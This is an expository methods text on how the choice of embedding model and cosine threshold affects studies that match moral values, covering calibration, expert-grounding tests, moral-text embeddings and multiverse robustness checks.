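Researchers who match values by cosine similarity usually pick one embedding model out of dozens. Another reasonable choice would give different matches and possibly a different conclusion. Repeating the analysis with other models can test for this, but using the same threshold for all of them would make the comparison meaningless.

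### Why 0.70 means different things in different models

Tacheny applied a cosine threshold of 0.80 to the same 1,379 sentence pairs in six embedding models, three of which are in the table. Pairs count as truly similar if people rated them at least 0.8 out of 1, which was true of 24.5% of them. The last column gives the results for the same threshold after an S-shaped curve has converted each model's cosines to the human rating scale.

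| Model | Pairs accepted at 0.80 | Precision | Precision after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 17.5% | 73.4% | 80.3% |
| bge-base | 41.8% | 52.3% | 84.9% |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 29.0% | 82.8% |

All six models rank the pairs similarly, and their rank correlations with human ratings are between 0.81 and 0.86. They differ mostly in the range of their cosines. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) reports the same difference for computer code. A cosine of 0.71 indicates a strong match in BGE-small, while E5-small gives most pairs that are distinct a cosine of about 0.85 and needs a threshold of about 0.92.

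Part of the difference comes from the temperature, a number by which many models divide each cosine before computing the training loss. E5 uses a temperature of 0.01, which turns a difference of 0.05 between two cosines into a difference of 5. If a related text scores 0.85 and an unrelated one 0.80, the loss is 0.007, compared with 0.67 at a temperature of 1. Training therefore does little to spread the scores out, and unrelated texts can keep high cosines.

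The pairs a model is trained on also affect the order of its scores, as well as their range. A model trained on paraphrases may therefore rank pairs of values differently from one trained mainly for search, using questions paired with passages that answer them.

### When two models give opposite answers

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether prompt A or prompt B produces more consistent values. The researcher runs each prompt twice and gets 100 pairs of values per prompt, each pairing a value from the first run with one from the second. People judge the two values to be the same in 60 of prompt A's pairs and 50 of prompt B's, so prompt A is more consistent. The figures in this example are invented.

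| | Prompt A: pairs matched | Prompt B: pairs matched | More consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 50 | A |
| Model X at 0.70 | 52 | 45 | A |
| Model Y at 0.70 | 80 | 90 | B |
| Model Y at 0.88, if its errors are even | 52 | 45 | A |
| Model Y at 0.88, if its errors are uneven | 52 | 60 | B |

At a threshold of 0.70, model X accepts 80% of the "same" pairs and 10% of the "different" pairs under both prompts. Model Y gives nearly every pair a high score. It accepts all the "same" pairs, half of prompt A's "different" pairs and 80% of prompt B's, perhaps because prompt B's items share a template. Model Y's ranking mostly reflects false matches.

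Raising model Y's threshold to 0.88 may bring it into agreement with model X. The two agree if model Y then accepts 80% of "same" pairs and 10% of "different" pairs under both prompts. But if it still accepts 40% of prompt B's "different" pairs, prompt B still ranks above prompt A. The researcher can detect this by measuring the error rates separately for each prompt. Correcting the counts with those rates gives (0.52 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.60 for prompt A and (0.60 − 0.40)/(0.80 − 0.40) = 0.50 for prompt B, which restores the right order.

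Real models differ in ways that recalibration can't fix. When Tacheny compared the similarity of two sentence pairs at a time, any two of the six models ranked the pairs in opposite order in 8.0% to 14.8% of comparisons. Rescaling a model's scores never changes their order, so these differences remain. They are probably more common in lists of moral values, because the values in one case are all about the same subject, while Tacheny's sentence pairs ranged from unrelated to nearly identical.

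### The Stakeholder Grounding Exercise

Rystrøm and colleagues tested how well embedding models reproduce experts' judgments of similarity. In their Stakeholder Grounding Exercise, an expert receives 20 short statements and arranges them on a flat canvas, with similar ones close together. Six experts arranged statements about Danish policy on responsible AI and the future of welfare. Another six arranged descriptions of how US federal agencies use AI.

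The researchers turned each layout into triplets. A triplet takes one statement and asks which of two others is closer to it. They then compared the experts' answers with each other and with those of 32 embedding models and two word-overlap baselines. The agreement score is

$$\alpha = 2 \times \text{share of triplets with the same answer} - 1$$

so 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Some triplets are nearly ties, so the researchers averaged the score over a range of cutoffs for how clearly an expert had separated the two options.

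The best models fell 18.2 points short of the agreement between experts on welfare, 26.9 points short on responsible AI and 16.1 points short on the US descriptions. The formula has a factor of 2, so the models matched the expert's answer about 9, 13 and 8 percentage points less often, respectively, than another expert did.

The models' mistakes followed a pattern. Experts placed a complaint about excessive central regulation closer to one about the slow revision of the Budget Law than to one about social inequality, because the Budget Law is a form of central regulation. The best model placed the complaint about central regulation closer to the one about social inequality. On responsible AI, the same model grouped statements about deliberate manipulation with statements about biased systems, which experts saw as different problems with different remedies.

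A model's rank on a general benchmark only partly predicted how well it did in the exercise. The rank correlation between models' results in the exercise and on the Danish part of MMTEB, a large collection of embedding tests, was 0.62. The best model in the exercise, an older one trained on paraphrases, was 14th on MMTEB. OpenAI's newer models did worse than expected from their benchmark ranks.

In the Danish study, a model's rank in the exercise predicted how well its clusters matched the experts' clusters better than MMTEB did, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.56 respectively. However, the researchers derived the experts' clusters and the triplets from the same layouts, which accounts for some of the 0.86 correlation. In the US study, people also compared less favorably with the models on clustering. Experts' clusters matched each other at 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical,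 and several models matched the experts slightly better than that.

The exercise is good evidence against using a leaderboard to choose a model for moral lists. It is weaker evidence about which model to choose, because policy statements are longer than most values and five of the six Danish experts worked at one think tank. The ranking barely changed when the researchers left experts out, so no single expert determined it, but a group with different training might have arranged the statements differently.

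The exercise also measures relative similarity, so it can't show whether two items are the same. An expert might place "patient privacy" closer to "medical confidentiality" than to "honesty" without considering the first two the same value. Researchers could still use the exercise to compare models on their own lists. The US experts took about ten minutes per layout, and a layout of 20 items covers all 190 pairs. But researchers would need same/different judgments to set the threshold.

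### An ethical-dilemma study with one embedding model

*Are LLMs Complicated Ethical Dilemma Analyzers?* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared expert opinions on 51 research-ethics dilemmas with answers from four language models and four people without expertise in ethics. The non-experts scored well below the models on two measures of wording: BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, and an edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another.

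The result for meaning is less clear. Du and colleagues measured it with cosines from the Universal Sentence Encoder, an embedding model published in 2018. They describe the non-experts' scores as comparable to the models' in the abstract, but report a moderate gap in the models' favour in the results section. The gap was small on TF-IDF, which counts shared words regardless of order and gives rare words more weight, so the contrast isn't simply between words and meaning. The non-experts also wrote much shorter answers, which would lower their BLEU and edit-distance scores even if they raised the same points.

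Another weakness is how the team chose its measures. They ranked ten answers from one model by hand, tried more than 20 measures, and kept those whose rankings were closest to theirs. The Universal Sentence Encoder and edit distance each put one pair of answers in the wrong order, so ten answers were too few to tell a measure of meaning from a measure of spelling. In the final score, the encoder got a weight of 0.54 and edit distance 0.08, based partly on a ranking of 20 more answers and partly on the team's judgment of importance.

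Repeating the analysis with a second embedding model would have taken little extra work, and could have shown whether the non-experts' moderate deficit in meaning came from their answers or from the embedding model. The ranking of the language models needs the same check because the top three were close, with overall scores of 0.453, 0.446 and 0.442.

### Embeddings trained on moral text

If general models confuse moral values, training one on moral text seems a natural remedy. Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024), in *Morality is Non-Binary*, tried this with about 35,000 tweets that people had labelled with moral foundations. They used a version of moral foundations theory with ten labels, a virtue and a vice for each of five foundations, such as care and harm or fairness and cheating.

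Each contrastive training example had a tweet, a second tweet with the same labels to pull closer, and a third to push away. The third tweet came from the opposite virtue or vice in half of the examples and from a different foundation in the other half.

They then sorted the words of a separate moral dictionary into ten clusters and measured purity, the share of words that carry the most common label in their cluster. Purity was 0.71 after this training and 0.56 for the same kind of model without additional training. Training on the tweets without their labels lowered it to 0.45.

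*Constructing a Pluralist Moral Sentence Embedding Space using Contrastive Learning* (Park, 2023), the thesis behind that paper, also tested classification. A simple classifier using the moral embeddings had an F1 of 68.4 on new tweets, up from 59.4 without moral training. An ordinary BERT classifier trained on the same training data scored 71.0, so the moral embeddings were not the best tool even for recognising the labels used to train them.

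*MoralCLIP* (2025) applied a similar idea to a model that embeds both images and text. The model's score for retrieving morally similar text rose from 38.7% to 61.8%.

Separating foundations better is a poor substitute for matching values, though. "Safety of the passengers" and "the driver's well-being" both belong to care, so the training would push them together even though they concern different people and can favour different actions. Opposites also remain a problem. In Park and colleagues' test set, fairness tweets had an average cosine of 0.72 with each other, 0.35 with cheating tweets and 0.27 with care tweets, so they were closer to the opposing vice than to another virtue. The subject of the tweets also affected the results. Care and purity had a cosine of 0.50, which the researchers link to religious language in tweets about a hurricane.

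Park and colleagues concluded that a model needs human labels to separate the moral foundations. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models represent all five as distinct directions after ordinary pretraining. These results are compatible because a vector can contain a distinction that has little effect on cosine similarity, as with negation. For lists of values, training a small classifier on the vectors of pairs labelled same or different may therefore make more sense than retraining the embedding model on broad moral categories.

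### Conclusions that survive a change of model

Large differences usually still appear when the embedding model is changed. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) tested whether a language model's repeated answers to a prompt are more alike than answers from different people. With a second embedding model, it found a gap in the same direction in all 13 languages and in 285 of the 299 pairings of a language with a language model (95%). The gap was smaller with the second embedding model, so the choice of embedding model affected the gap's size much more than its direction.

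That study also used a measure that doesn't rely on embeddings, the overlap in four-character sequences. This measure agreed with the original embedding model on the direction of the gap in 97.7% of the combinations. A check without embeddings is valuable because embedding models could all share a fault. Character overlap would be too crude for moral lists, so a judge model or a sample matched by hand would be a better check.

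*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) measured how much a model's answers changed when it took on a persona. Effect sizes varied considerably across four embedding models, but "Child" and "Comedian" always had the largest effects and medical personas had smaller ones. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* likewise found that the correlations between its similarity measures were much the same across three embedding models.

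Other results depend heavily on the embedding model. *QOuLiPo* (2026) represented each of four texts as a network in which every passage was linked to its eight nearest neighbours. The largest set of passages with no links between them made up 25% to 31% of the network in every text under all three embedding models. But a second property, which the paper calls rigidity, ranged from 0.118 to 0.706, and which texts were most rigid depended on the embedding model.

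The average distance between embeddings, a common measure of how varied a set of texts is, can also change with the embedding model. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested it on collections of Wikipedia sentences that differed in how many topics they covered or in how evenly they covered 50 topics. The measure detected both kinds of difference poorly with MiniLM and reasonably well with Qwen3. With E5, it detected differences in evenness well but differences in the number of topics poorly. A claim that one prompt produces more varied values than another could therefore depend on the embedding model if it is based on average distance.

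Absolute agreement rates, such as "the two runs share 62% of their values", are the most fragile results because they depend on the threshold, the text preparation and the list score as well as the model. Calibration reduces the difference between models but doesn't remove it. In Tacheny's tests, two models' scores for the same pair differed by 0.18 on average before calibration and by 0.07 to 0.08 after it.

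### Repeating the analysis over many settings

Social scientists call a repetition over all the reasonable choices a multiverse analysis. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, repeated three published studies this way. One had found that countries trading more with China publish more news about it. The estimate was positive in all 144 combinations of settings, but in some of them the margin of error included zero. For moral lists, the procedure could be:

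1. Collect candidate embedding models from different developers, with different kinds of training.
2. Test them on the calibration set and keep every model whose accuracy is close to the best.
3. List the text preparations and list scores that suit the question equally well.
4. Choose a threshold for each combination of model and preparation, plus one on either side that does almost as well.
5. Write all of this down before seeing the main result.
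6. Run every combination, with a margin of error for each.

Researchers can reuse the calibration set for every model, because the labels don't depend on the scores. If they sampled the set from bands of one model's cosines, the sampling weights remain valid for the other models, but the estimates for those models are less certain. A pair from the first model's lowest band represents many other pairs in the study, so it has a large weight. If another model gives that pair a high score, that one label can change the model's estimated precision a lot. Labelling extra pairs on which the models disagree reduces this problem.

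Small differences in accuracy are a poor reason to drop a model, because a calibration set with 100 "same" pairs can't reliably separate a recall of 85% from one of 81%. Public benchmarks won't settle the choice either, because their rankings can change when the texts are reworded. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) reworded the texts in existing tests and found an average agreement (Kendall's tau) of 0.555 between the new and original model rankings on English texts, so about 22% of the pairs of models changed order.

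The test needs to vary how the embeddings are prepared as well as which model produces them. In Liu and Shu's study, subtracting the average embedding and rescaling reversed the finding about AI-assisted stories in all three embedding models. Comparing the models using only one method of preparation would therefore have made either result look reliable.

Adding settings doesn't always improve the test. Linde and colleagues warn that poor settings can make a sound finding look unreliable, and that many near-identical settings can make a weak finding look robust. They recommend combining only equally defensible choices. Using a threshold of 0.70 in every model doesn't qualify, because a calibrated threshold is clearly better. Whether "near" pairs count as the same or as different changes what the test measures, so the two sets of results belong in separate tables.

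### What to report

Suppose a study uses four embedding models, three thresholds for each and two text preparations, which makes 24 settings. The table shows invented results for prompt A's lead over prompt B in F1.

| Model | Prompt A's lead | Settings in which A leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 to 0.14 | 6 of 6 |
| 2 | 0.05 to 0.11 | 6 of 6 |
| 3 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 6 of 6 |
| 4 | −0.03 to 0.01 | 2 of 6 |
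| All | −0.03 to 0.14 | 20 of 24 |

Prompt A leads in 83% of the settings. This percentage is not the probability that prompt A is more consistent, because all the settings use the same answers and the percentage depends on which models are included. Adding two near-copies of model 1 would raise it to 89% (32 of 36) without any new evidence.

The breakdown by model is more useful than the total because all four failures come from model 4. If that model is as accurate as the others on the calibration set, the researchers should report that the conclusion depends on the embedding model. Dropping model 4 after seeing the result would defeat the purpose of the test. The researchers can then read the pairs that model 4 classifies differently from the other models and judge which classifications are right.

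The report should also include failed runs. In another of Linde and colleagues' case studies, one language model gave no usable label for more than half of the texts, and the missing labels were spread unevenly across political parties. A judge model that fails more often on long items could distort a comparison between prompts in the same way.

To repeat the embedding step, readers need the model's exact name and version, the date of use, the vector length, and any instruction added to the text. Rystrøm and colleagues found that, for models that take instructions, changing the instruction raised the agreement score by up to 0.08. Commercial models are riskier because the provider can change or withdraw them. Linde and colleagues left two commercial models out of their replication because they couldn't reproduce the results. If researchers include at least one downloadable model and publish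 the vectors and human labels, others can check the matches even after a commercial model is no longer available.
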